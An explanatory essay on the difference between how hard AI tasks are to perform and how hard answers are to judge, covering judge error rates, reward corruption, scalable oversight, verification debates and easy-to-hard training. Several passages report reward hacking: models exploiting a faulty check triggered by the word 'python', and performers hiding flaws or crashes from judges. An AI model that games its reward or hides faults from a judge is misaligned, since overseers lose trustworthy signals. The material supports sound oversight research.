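# Hard to perform and hard to judge: two kinds of difficulty in the data used to train and oversee AI

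## The two difficulties and how each is measured

Developers use judgements about which answers are good to train AI systems and to test the finished systems. *Performing difficulty* is how hard it is to produce a correct or good answer, and *judging difficulty* is how hard it is to tell whether a given answer is correct or good. The performer is the person or model that produces the answer, and the judge is the person, model or program that decides whether it is good. To score either of them, researchers need a ground truth, which is the answer or verdict they take as correct.

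Everyday tasks include all four combinations of easy or hard to perform and easy or hard to judge. Adding up a short shopping bill is easy, and so is checking the total. Beating a chess master is hard, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won. Signing your name is much easier than working out whether a given scribble is your signature, as Leike (2023) remarked in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Setting a country's economic policy is hard, and so is judging it. Leike, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), doubted that anyone has a good system for figuring out which policies are good.

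A supervisor who cannot write a good answer herself can still train a model if she can recognize a good answer. If she can't, she will sometimes reward wrong answers, however easily the model can produce right ones.

### How judgements get into training and testing

Judgements reach a model in several forms. A label is a correct answer or a verdict attached to an example, and the model learns to reproduce it. A preference records which answers people rate above others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reinforce behaviour that human evaluators rate highly and penalise behaviour they rate poorly (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). A reward is a number that the judge gives to each answer during training. For most open reasoning models, this number comes from a machine check, a program that decides whether an answer passes, for instance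 by comparing it with an answer key or running code against tests.

In rough outline, a model trained on rewards writes several answers to one question, say eight, and the judge gives each a 1 or a 0. The training procedure subtracts the group's average from each answer's reward, divides by the spread of the rewards, and adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The ground truth affects these steps only through the judge's verdicts. If the judge passes two wrong answers, they become more likely along with the right ones.

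When the developer then tests the model, its answers have to be marked again. If the same judge marks them in both training and testing, the test won't reveal that judge's mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty judges and checks, includes an experiment by Agrawal in which the reward came from a model that scores individual reasoning steps. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 71% to 31% while the reward went up, so a developer who looked only at that judge's scores would have thought the model was steadily improving.

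### Measuring performing difficulty

The most direct measure is the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured a problem's difficulty as the average solve rate of 15 models, each of which attempted the problem 64 times, so a high number means an easy problem. Averaging across models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, though the result still depends on which models are included.

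Difficulty can also be measured by human time, as in time-horizon tests, which grade tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Time is a rough guide, because some tasks, such as copying out a telephone directory, are long but easy. A third measure is the expertise a task demands. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts tried one another's questions, and physicists did find the chemistry questions hard. According to a speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, models had saturated GPQA by the winter of 2025, about two years after its release, although the questions were still just as hard for physicists.

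Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used seven measures of difficulty, including school grade, an expert's rating, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the question. By their account, a problem may be hard because it needs special training or a lot of time, because people feel unsure of their own solution or disagree with others of similar expertise, or because experts know a method that works but is costly or noisy. This list mixes trouble producing an answer with trouble knowing whether it is right, because in question answering the label is the answer, and whoever writes the label has to solve the problem. Marking somebody else's answer right or wrong is a different job, which a labeller may find easier or harder.

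Human ratings of difficulty also become unreliable for the hardest problems. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out that a frontier problem may look difficult because it needs a new insight, because its wording leaves something out, because the rater lacks background knowledge, or because it has no solution. The rater would almost have to solve the problem to tell which reason applies.

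### Measuring judging difficulty

A judge can go wrong in two directions, so it takes two numbers to describe one. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2

All three require a ground truth, which supervisors often lack. Disagreement between judges can be measured without one, as can the time or money spent on a verdict. But agreement is weak evidence that judges are right, since they may make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the verdicts of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

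Leike also proposed creating a ground truth by planting a flaw in a real model answer and showing evaluators either the original or the flawed version. The share of planted flaws they find measures how well they judge, even though nobody knows how good the original was. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) warned that the choice of flaws matters a lot and that natural ones are difficult to make. Evaluators who catch every clumsily planted flaw may still miss the errors a model makes on its own.

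### Why a plain percentage misleads

Suppose a model produces 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A judge that accepts every answer agrees with the ground truth 80% of the time. Its true positive rate is 100% and its true negative rate is 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. A second judge that accepts 75% of the right answers and rejects 75% of the wrong ones agrees with the ground truth only 75% of the time, but unlike the first judge, it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

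The difference matters in training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when a judge with known error rates supplies the rewards. Write J for the true positive rate minus the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If *p* is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, then in their simplified model *p* changes over time at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

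where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. Everything in this expression apart from J and the minus sign is positive, so J alone decides the direction. With J above zero, wrong answers die out. With J below zero they take over, and at exactly zero the model drifts without improving. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted verdicts and found the change of direction where the theory puts it. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The judge that accepts everything therefore has a J of zero and teaches nothing, for all its 80% agreement.

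In testing, J turns up again. A judge's errors make the reported score differ from the true one:

reported score = true positive rate × true accuracy + (1 − true negative rate) × (1 − true accuracy)

If a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%, a model that is right 60% of the time will have a measured accuracy of 66%. If the model improves to 70%, its measured accuracy rises to 72%. The ten-point gain appears as six points because J for this judge is 0.6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes the extreme case, in which a judge that calls every answer correct reports 100% regardless of the model's true accuracy. Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can solve the equation for the true accuracy. However, the solution divides by J, so its variance grows as 1/J², and halving J quadruples the variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in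 LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that with poor judges, even corrected scores can rank two models in the wrong order.

Solve rates and judging accuracies can't be compared directly, because guessing produces a different score on each. Guessing scores close to 0% on GSM8K, where the model must write out a number, 25% on a question with four options, and 50% balanced accuracy on a right-or-wrong verdict. So a model that solves 60% of GSM8K problems and judges answers to them with 60% balanced accuracy is not equally good at both. Measured as a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, it scores 60% at solving and 20% at judging. This rescaling corrects only for guessing. A judge's accuracy also depends on whose answers it sees, since absurd wrong answers are easy to reject.

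Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a common unit. They define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the performer's solve rate. If a performer keeps trying until the judge accepts, this is the improvement the judge brings in the long run. In tests with 144 pairings of performer and judge, the predicted gains tracked the real ones, and more closely with ten attempts than with three. For the two judges above:

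| | Accepts everything | Right three times in four on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ground truth | 80% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| J | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct share of accepted answers | 80% | 92% |
| Verifier gain | 0 points | 12 points |

If a performer is right 95% of the time, even a perfect judge can raise accuracy by only five percentage points, so a small gain may reflect a strong performer rather than a weak judge.

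Multiple-choice tests are hard to classify as tests of either producing or judging answers. A test-taker choosing among four options knows that one is right, while someone judging a single answer has no such guarantee. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) concludes that a perfect judge of single answers could pass any multiple-choice test by checking each option in turn, but a test-taker who always picks the right option might be unable to recognise a wrong answer shown on its own. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of whether models can write as people of the past would have written, reports that reasoning models rejected their own earlier wrong answers when these reappeared among the options. This is evidence that the models can recognise better answers than they produce, but it doesn't show whether they would have rejected the same wrong answers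 without a better option present.

### The gap recovered

Many experiments in this field ask how much of the benefit of correct labels survives when the labels are poor, or when they cover only easy questions. The usual yardstick is the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Each term is a score on the same test. The ceiling is the score after training on correct labels, and the floor is a weaker baseline. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and used the weak model's score as the floor. In one set of results from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4%, the strong model trained on its labels scored 16.8%, and the strong model trained on correct labels scored 19.6%. The gap recovered is 5.4 of the 8.2 points, or about 66%.

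Hase and colleagues instead used the strong model's score with no training examples as the floor, because a strong model without training may already beat a weak model with it. In that case, using the weak model's score as the floor would overstate how much the method recovers. If the untrained strong model in the example had scored 15%, the same 16.8% would count as 39% recovered. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the weak model's score as its floor, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those of Hase and colleagues.

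The ceiling is not a fixed limit either. In the same set of results, a version of the method that filtered the weak labels reached 21.2%, or 120% of the gap, which means only that training on correct labels did not give the best achievable result. When the floor and ceiling are close together, small differences in accuracy become large differences in the share of the gap recovered. With 8.2 points between them, one point of accuracy changes that share by 12 percentage points.

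### Why judging can be hard

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists conditions that make an answer easy to check: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the result of a check closely matches the quality of the answer. Judging becomes hard when one of these conditions fails, and the remedy depends on which condition it is.

Sometimes the only difficulty in judging work is the cost of a competent judge's time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term *scalable oversight* for this problem. In its example of an office-cleaning robot, the designer wants to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. The user is competent to judge, but nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designer relies on quicker signals, such as whether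 any dirt is visible. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), names both the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. More money can buy more of a competent judge's time, but it doesn't help a judge who couldn't assess the work however long she looked.

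In other cases, the right answer becomes known only later. A forecast for next spring can't be checked until then, a business plan makes predictions that take time to come true or fail, and faulty code may run for months before it breaks. Developers can use this delayed ground truth for training if they can wait and they keep records. For some work, the wait has no clear end. One example is research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* relays a common argument that even peer review often fails to show how much an idea matters, and that only time and the idea's effect on the world can.

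Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle, because a question may already have a true answer that the judge can't determine. Hase and colleagues cite error rates of up to 40% among doctoral students and PhD holders on sufficiently specialised physics problems, all of which have objective answers. Hiring a better expert solves this only if one is available.

When a task has no clear criteria for success, even the best expert has nothing definite to apply. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, and separates tasks with unclear goals from tasks with clear goals whose success is hard to check. Only tasks with unclear goals lack criteria in this sense. For example, if two reasonable people want different things from "make this game more fun", inspecting the game for longer will not settle their disagreement.

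Finally, the performer may have shaped the answer to please the judge. Amodei and colleagues imagined the robot covering a mess with something it cannot see through, or sweeping it under the rug. A model can learn to do this in training without any intention to deceive. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which affect correct or wrong answers regardless of their content, from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer that a model can learn to produce. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a faulty check on arithmetic problems accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with this check solved 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, against 85.6% with a sound check. Measuring J before training would not reveal this problem, because few answers contain the trigger at that point. This kind of judging difficulty depends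 on the particular combination of judge and performer, so an error rate measured on a fixed set of answers will tend to understate it.

### What would show the two coming apart

One kind of evidence comes from individual items. If performing and judging were a single difficulty, the questions that performers fail most often would also be the ones that judges get wrong most often. Questions that are high on one measure and low on the other are evidence against this, provided there are more of them than chance would produce. Chance produces quite a few, because a model that solves a problem half the time will still fail four attempts in a row one time in sixteen, and an experimenter who stopped at four attempts would class that problem among the hardest. Each item therefore needs enough attempts and enough verdicts to distinguish a real mismatch from chance.

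The choice of items also matters. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks, requires each task to be difficult and to be checkable by a program that is almost certain to catch errors and accept correct solutions. Almost by definition, tests built to that standard contain tasks that are hard to perform and easy to judge. These tests prove that such tasks exist but cannot show how common they are in ordinary work, because the standard excludes tasks that are hard to judge.

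Interventions give stronger evidence, because the experimenter changes one difficulty and observes the other. Halving the judges' time, or corrupting a known share of the labels, leaves the questions as hard to answer as before. Training can also change how easy a model's answers are to check. Leike described an experiment at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems, in which one model tried to convince a small judge of correct solutions, another tried to convince it of wrong ones, and the judge learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the answers faster and more accurately. When the experimenters rewarded correctness alone, their accuracy fell. The difficulty of judging therefore changed even though the problems were the same. However, the two difficulties were not fully separated, because the model that wrote checkable solutions also solved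 fewer problems than it could have.

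## The claim that judging is easier than doing

People who train AI on human judgements usually assume that judging is easier than doing. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) stated this assumption openly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed training a *reward model*, which learns from a user's feedback to score outcomes, and then using reinforcement learning to train a second system to earn high scores. They assumed that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" could mean requiring less labour or fewer insights, or it could have the more formal sense used in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

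The assumption that judging is easier than doing is the reason to collect judgements instead of demonstrations. A person who demonstrates a task must already know a nearly optimal way to do it, and a system that imitates her will rarely become much better than she is. Scoring outcomes doesn't require knowing which earlier steps led to success. Leike and colleagues hoped that training on judgements would produce results like Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. They also wanted to apply the method repeatedly, so that systems trained on simpler tasks would help users evaluate harder ones.

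Leike and colleagues noted an exception to their claim. A performer can answer a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, but a judge who sees only the word "yes" has to work out the answer. They argued that judging becomes easier than performing again if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This depends on the judge noticing when a step in the explanation is false, because a fluent explanation may otherwise only make her more confident in a wrong answer.

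### Wei's verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, restated the idea in 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He mostly compares the time it takes to check an answer with the time it takes to find one, and he gives examples in all three directions:

- **Easier to check:** a sudoku takes a long time to solve, but a finished grid is trivial to check. A team of engineers may spend years on the code behind a site like Instagram, while a layperson can quickly see whether the site works.
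- **About equal:** checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them. Following somebody else's data-processing code can take as long as writing your own.
- **Harder to check:** fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

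Preparation can move a task from one group to another. An answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition maths problem, and good test cases spare a judge the tedium of reading code. But someone has to write the key or the tests, so part of the difficulty moves to an earlier stage. Sometimes preparation helps less. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it easier to mark answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on the list.

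Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He adds a fifth condition to the four already described (agreement on what is good, speed, checks in bulk, and a close match with quality), which is that it should be easy to rank many solutions to one problem. One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size, meets all five conditions. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score well, worked on problems of this type.

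This claim is narrower than the one from 2018, because Wei describes only what happens when judging is easy and accepts that it sometimes isn't. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he also notes that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions, so results on them can't show how well AI does on tasks that don't meet those conditions.

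### Answers that come with a certificate

For some problems, complexity theory gives a precise way to compare the difficulty of checking an answer with that of finding one. One example is deciding whether a network of points joined by lines contains a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a route along the lines that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. A program can check a proposed route through 20 points by confirming that the route includes each point once and that the 20 lines it uses exist. A program that searches by brute force may have to try 19!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. Faster methods exist, but all the known ones take exponentially long on the hardest large networks.

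The route is a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets a judge confirm a "yes" quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of those that a program can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes the open question of whether P equals NP as whether polynomial-time verification guarantees a polynomial-time solution. Most experts believe it doesn't. If they are right, some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

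Digital signatures depend on the same asymmetry. A listener pointed out during Leike's 2023 talk that they are very hard to produce without the secret key, but anyone can verify them.

The guarantee applies only to networks that have a Hamiltonian cycle, where the cycle itself is the proof. If a network has none, nobody knows of a short proof that would always convince a judge of that.

### Learning to verify without learning to generate

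A person can check a route that she could never have found. It is less obvious that a language model can, because in some reward models the same probabilities serve for both writing and judging. Such an *implicit reward model* scores an answer *y* to a question *x* as

reward = β × ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability it gave before training, and β is a positive constant. Raising an answer's reward makes the model more likely to write it. These models often judge worse than ordinary reward models, which have a separate output for the score. Some researchers suspected that this was because they had to learn to generate correct answers as well.

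Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that a language model can learn to judge answers correctly without becoming much more likely to write correct ones. Their theorem shows that a model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one even if training multiplies its chance of writing a correct answer by no more than exp(δ/β). This is possible because the reward depends on the factor by which training changes an answer's probability, and a tiny probability can grow several times over and still be tiny. If δ equals β, the limit is about 2.7, so a model that wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts before training could become a perfect judge while still succeeding fewer than three times in a billion.

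They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, using Pythia-1B, a small language model. Each training example contained a network, one route that was a Hamiltonian cycle and one that wasn't. On new networks, the implicit reward model scored the right route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model and 50% for guessing. When asked to produce a cycle, the implicit reward model failed every time, even on the networks it had trained on.

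So a model can judge a task well and still perform it badly. The theorem shows only that such a judge can exist, and the experiment covers one artificial task for which correct labels are easy to get. The judging can also fail when the wording changes. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the ordinary kind remained perfect, but the implicit kind chose correctly only about 2% of the time.

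### The search argument for creative work

No certificate can prove that a story is good. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue that judging stories is still easier than writing them, because a writer has to search a vast space of possible stories while a reader only has to rank the ones in front of her. To test this, they had a model write several stories for the same prompt, compare every pair and pick the overall winner. They say a model has a *generation-verification gap* if its picks are better on average than its single attempts.

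GPT-5.2 supplied the ground truth. The model's picks beat single attempts more than half the time, even when it chose between only two stories. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

For a choice between two stories, Motwani and colleagues show that the gap is a product:

gap = quality diversity × judge skill

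Quality diversity is the average difference in quality between two of the model's stories. Judge skill is the judge's chance of preferring the better story, minus one half, with larger differences in quality counting for more. If every pair differs by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge prefers the better story 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the judge does so only 40% of the time, the gap is −0.02, and choosing at random would be better.

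Even a judge who is right only 51% of the time on every pair produces a positive gap, provided that the stories differ at all. A positive gap thus shows that the judgements are useful, but not that judging is easier than writing in any stronger sense.

The judgements were useful for training too. Motwani and colleagues used a frozen copy of the smaller model to compare the stories that the model wrote during training, and introduced a new criterion every 100 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. But a judge can become less reliable as the model it judges changes. When the researchers trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, scores on that criterion kept rising, while the overall quality of the stories peaked around step 100 and then fell.

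### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the appeal to complexity theory is close to circular. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the claim that verification is easier within NP covers only problems selected for being easy to verify. He called this "a less impressive claim".

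His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but no program can correctly decide whether any given program halts. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite of the result, so the decider would be wrong about that program. A commenter offered a less extreme example. Multiplying two primes produces a semiprime, a number with exactly two prime factors, but checking whether a large number is a semiprime may require factoring it.

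Several commenters replied that a judge can get help. The person who multiplied the primes can hand them over, which makes the check easy again. A supervisor who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. This works as long as she knows that she is unsure. In the discussion of a later essay by Wentworth, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, one commenter argued that a reviewer can reject answers she is unsure about, and that the danger lies in answers she wrongly feels sure about.

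Wentworth thought that the difficulty comes from claims about all possible inputs, and that it gets worse when an adversary is looking for a case that will fool the judge. He also doubted that everyday experience is a good guide. He argued that people find reviewing papers easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a mistake meant a death sentence. His opponent in the thread replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

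For training, this reply has some support. In Rad and colleagues' simplified model, wrong answers die out whenever the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The reply is less reassuring to someone who has to rely on a single answer.

Wentworth also suspected a selection effect. Tasks that are easy to check are the easiest to outsource, so people think of those tasks when they think about delegation, and they don't count flaws that nobody can recognise. His opponent answered that one can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise. He gave the example of software, where someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by exploiting it. He had also looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide misbehaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody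 pointed them out.

In the later essay, Wentworth applied his objection to shopping. He expects that most things in his house, such as the refrigerator, have flaws he has never noticed but would pay to remove, so the manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Judging can be hard, as he argues, and still be easier than doing. Choosing a refrigerator is much easier than building one, even if the buyer chooses badly. This comparison is of limited use to a supervisor, because her training data is affected by how often she judges wrongly.

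### Two claims about one program

The disagreement is easier to see with a single program that reads a 64-bit number. Suppose the performer claims that *this input crashes the program*. The judge runs the program on that input and watches. The input serves as a certificate, and checking it takes a moment even if finding it took a year. (Some bugs are hard to reproduce, but a crash that depends only on the input is not one of them.)

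Now suppose the performer claims that *no input crashes the program*. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and at a billion runs a second the judge would need about 585 years to try them all. Random tests help only if crashes are common. If one input in a million causes a crash, a thousand random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding one. A performer who wanted to hide a crash could make it happen on only a single input.

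The judge and the program are the same in both cases, but the judge's work has grown from one run to centuries of runs. Producing the answer may well become easier. Finding a crash in well-tested software can take an expert months, whereas anyone can write a short program that never crashes. A judge can check a short program too, but she may be given a longer one. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* noted that people who write code can stay within what they understand, while people who check it have to deal with whatever others have written.

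The performer can make the universal claim easier to judge by supplying a proof that a machine can check. The judge can also limit what she accepts. For example, it is hard to tell whether arbitrary web code from a user is harmless, so many sites accept only a simpler format such as Markdown.

A third option is to have an AI critic search for inputs that crash a program, and to reject the program if one of them really crashes it. The judge then never rejects a sound program, so her true positive rate is 100%. Her true negative rate is the share of faulty programs in which the critic finds a crash. If that share is 60%, and 20 programs out of 100 are faulty, she accepts 88 programs, eight of which are faulty. Fixing each reported crash and asking again improves the programs. But a commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objected that this gives her no reason to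 trust the critic when it reports no faults. If she uses these verdicts for training, she will also reward programs with faults that the critic can't find.

### Which tasks the claim covers

The claim that judging is easier than doing is most secure when a good answer comes with evidence that the judge can check in a manageable number of steps, as with a completed sudoku, a route through a network or an input that crashes a program. The evidence must also cover everything the judge cares about. Wei's layperson can quickly see that a website loads and displays photographs. But if "works" also means that nobody can steal the users' passwords, she has to judge a claim about every possible attack, which she can't do by looking at the site. For stories, support for the claim comes from measurements of particular judges and performers, and those can change during training.

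On other tasks, how hard an answer is to produce is a poor guide to how hard it is to judge. A commenter on Wentworth's first post pointed out that for yes-or-no problems, judging can't be harder than solving, because the judge can ignore the performer's evidence and solve the problem herself. But this helps only a judge who has the performer's abilities and enough time. A supervisor whose model is better at the task than she is can't rely on solving it herself, so she has to measure how often she misjudges the model's answers.

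## Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

A supervisor who can't judge answers to hard questions may not need to judge them during training. She can label only the questions she is sure about, train the model on those, and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard training. Experiments on it can help separate the two kinds of difficulty only if it is clear whether the hard questions are hard to answer or their answers are hard to judge.

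### What counted as hard

Most later work starts from the 2024 experiments by Hase and colleagues. Of their five senses of "hard", mentioned earlier, the need for special training and the need for a lot of time make a task hard to perform. Doubt about one's own solution and disagreement among people with similar expertise make an answer hard to judge. A costly or noisy method involves both kinds of difficulty, because cost makes an answer harder to produce and noise leaves experts in doubt about it.

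To sort questions into easy and hard, the researchers used seven measures:

| Measure | What it records | Which difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| School grade | The level of education at which people can usually answer | Performing |
| Expert rating | How hard an expert considers the question, from 1 to 3 | Mostly performing, depending on what the expert had in mind |
| Cognitive skill | What the question demands, from remembering to evaluating | Performing |
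| Reasoning steps | How many facts or sub-problems the answer combines | Performing, though a judge who follows the working has more to check too |
| Question length | Number of words | An indirect sign of either |
| Answer length | Number of characters | An indirect sign of either |
| Minimum description length | How little probability smaller models give to the right answer, averaged over different amounts of training | Performing, by models |

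The table has no separate measure of how hard an answer is to judge, such as how often people misjudge it, how long they take to decide or how often they disagree. The experiments therefore mainly test whether training on questions that are easy to answer transfers to questions that are hard to answer.

The measures also correlated only weakly with one another, so a question that is hard by one measure may be easy by another. A long question, for example, may require only recall. Models still did worse on harder questions by almost every measure, so almost all of the measures track something that makes questions harder for models.

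### Most of the gap, with wide margins

Hase and colleagues used four question sets with known answers: grade-school science (ARC), high-school and college science and mathematics (part of a larger test called MMLU), yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA), and math word problems (GSM8K). Depending on the set, easy versus hard meant third to fifth grade versus eighth grade, high school versus college, or two to three reasoning steps versus six or more.

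The experiments used open models with 7 billion to about 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama-2-70B. The simplest version put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and left the model unchanged. Other versions used 160 examples either to train a small classifier on the model's internal activations or to fine-tune the model lightly. Each version compared results on the same hard questions with easy examples, hard examples and no examples. The gap recovered is the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy ones also provide.

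With examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70B recovered between 72% and 100% of the gap on hard questions:

| Question set and measure | Gap recovered | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 96% | ±10 points |
| ARC, expert rating | 98% | ±36 points |
| ARC, cognitive skill | 100% | ±20 points |
| MMLU, high school or college | 97% | ±59 points |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 points |
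| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 points |

The result is well supported for grade-school science but much less certain elsewhere. For StrategyQA, the interval runs from −21% to 165%, so the data are compatible with easy examples having no benefit. One reason for the uncertainty is that only 427 hard questions were available for testing on StrategyQA and 333 on GSM8K.

Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model acquired in its original training, however hard the test question is, since ten high-school questions can't teach a model college chemistry. They tested whether the examples merely taught the format of the task by using trivially simple problems in the same format. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format was not the whole explanation. They couldn't rule out that the models had already seen some of the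 test questions, in which case the examples might have helped the models recall answers.

The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On college test questions, eighth-grade examples in the prompt recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

### When hard labels cost more or contain more errors

If easy examples work almost as well as hard ones, a developer may do better by collecting more of them. Hase and colleagues tested this by assuming that a hard example costs twice as much to label as an easy one, so 40 easy examples cost the same as 20 hard ones. For the same money, training on easy examples usually led to higher accuracy on hard questions.

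They also mislabelled a chosen share of the easy MMLU examples and twice that share of the hard ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy examples gave better results on hard questions than training on the hard ones. Errors on that scale are plausible, because estimated expert accuracy is about 90% on MMLU and at most 72% on the difficult graduate-level questions of GPQA.

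The difficulty of judging answers affects training partly through label errors, but here the experimenters chose the error rates instead of measuring how often labellers make mistakes. They also always gave the hard questions twice the error rate of the easy ones. The experiment can therefore inform a practical choice between two sources of data, but it cannot show how much of the harm comes from wrong labels and how much from the questions being hard, because it did not vary error rate and difficulty independently.

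### People could judge every question

Calculating the gap recovered requires correct labels for the hard questions, both to train the model that sets the ceiling and to mark the test. Hase and colleagues could therefore use only questions that people had already labelled reliably. They warn that their results may not extend to questions that people can't label accurately even with enormous effort, such as unsolved scientific ones.

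The easy and hard questions differ in how much a performer needs to know or work out, but somebody could judge the answers to all of them. A supervisor who needs easy-to-hard training because nobody can label her hard questions has to assume that the transfer extends to those questions too.

### Ranking questions by which models fail them

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, replaced human measures of difficulty with one based only on models. They used item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each student has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and

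probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A student with an ability θ of 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty β of −1, a 50% chance if the difficulty is 1, and a 12% chance if it is 3. A computer looks for the values of θ and β that best fit all the observed answers. When every student has attempted every question, ordering the questions from lowest to highest estimated difficulty is the same as ordering them from highest to lowest solve rate.

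Here the "students" were language models. Kordi and colleagues took answers from a public leaderboard for six question sets, each answered by 4,354 to 5,870 models. They divided each set into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. The difficulty order hardly changed when they used only a quarter of the models.

This ranking measures only how hard questions are to answer, because its only input is a table of right and wrong answers. If the same number of models fail two questions, the questions count as equally hard, even if a wrong answer to one is obvious and a wrong answer to the other would fool an expert. Difficulty in judging can affect the ranking only through mistakes in the answer key, which make a question look hard because good models disagree with the key. When the researchers checked the hardest GSM8K group, they found five such mistakes, affecting fewer than 4% of its questions.

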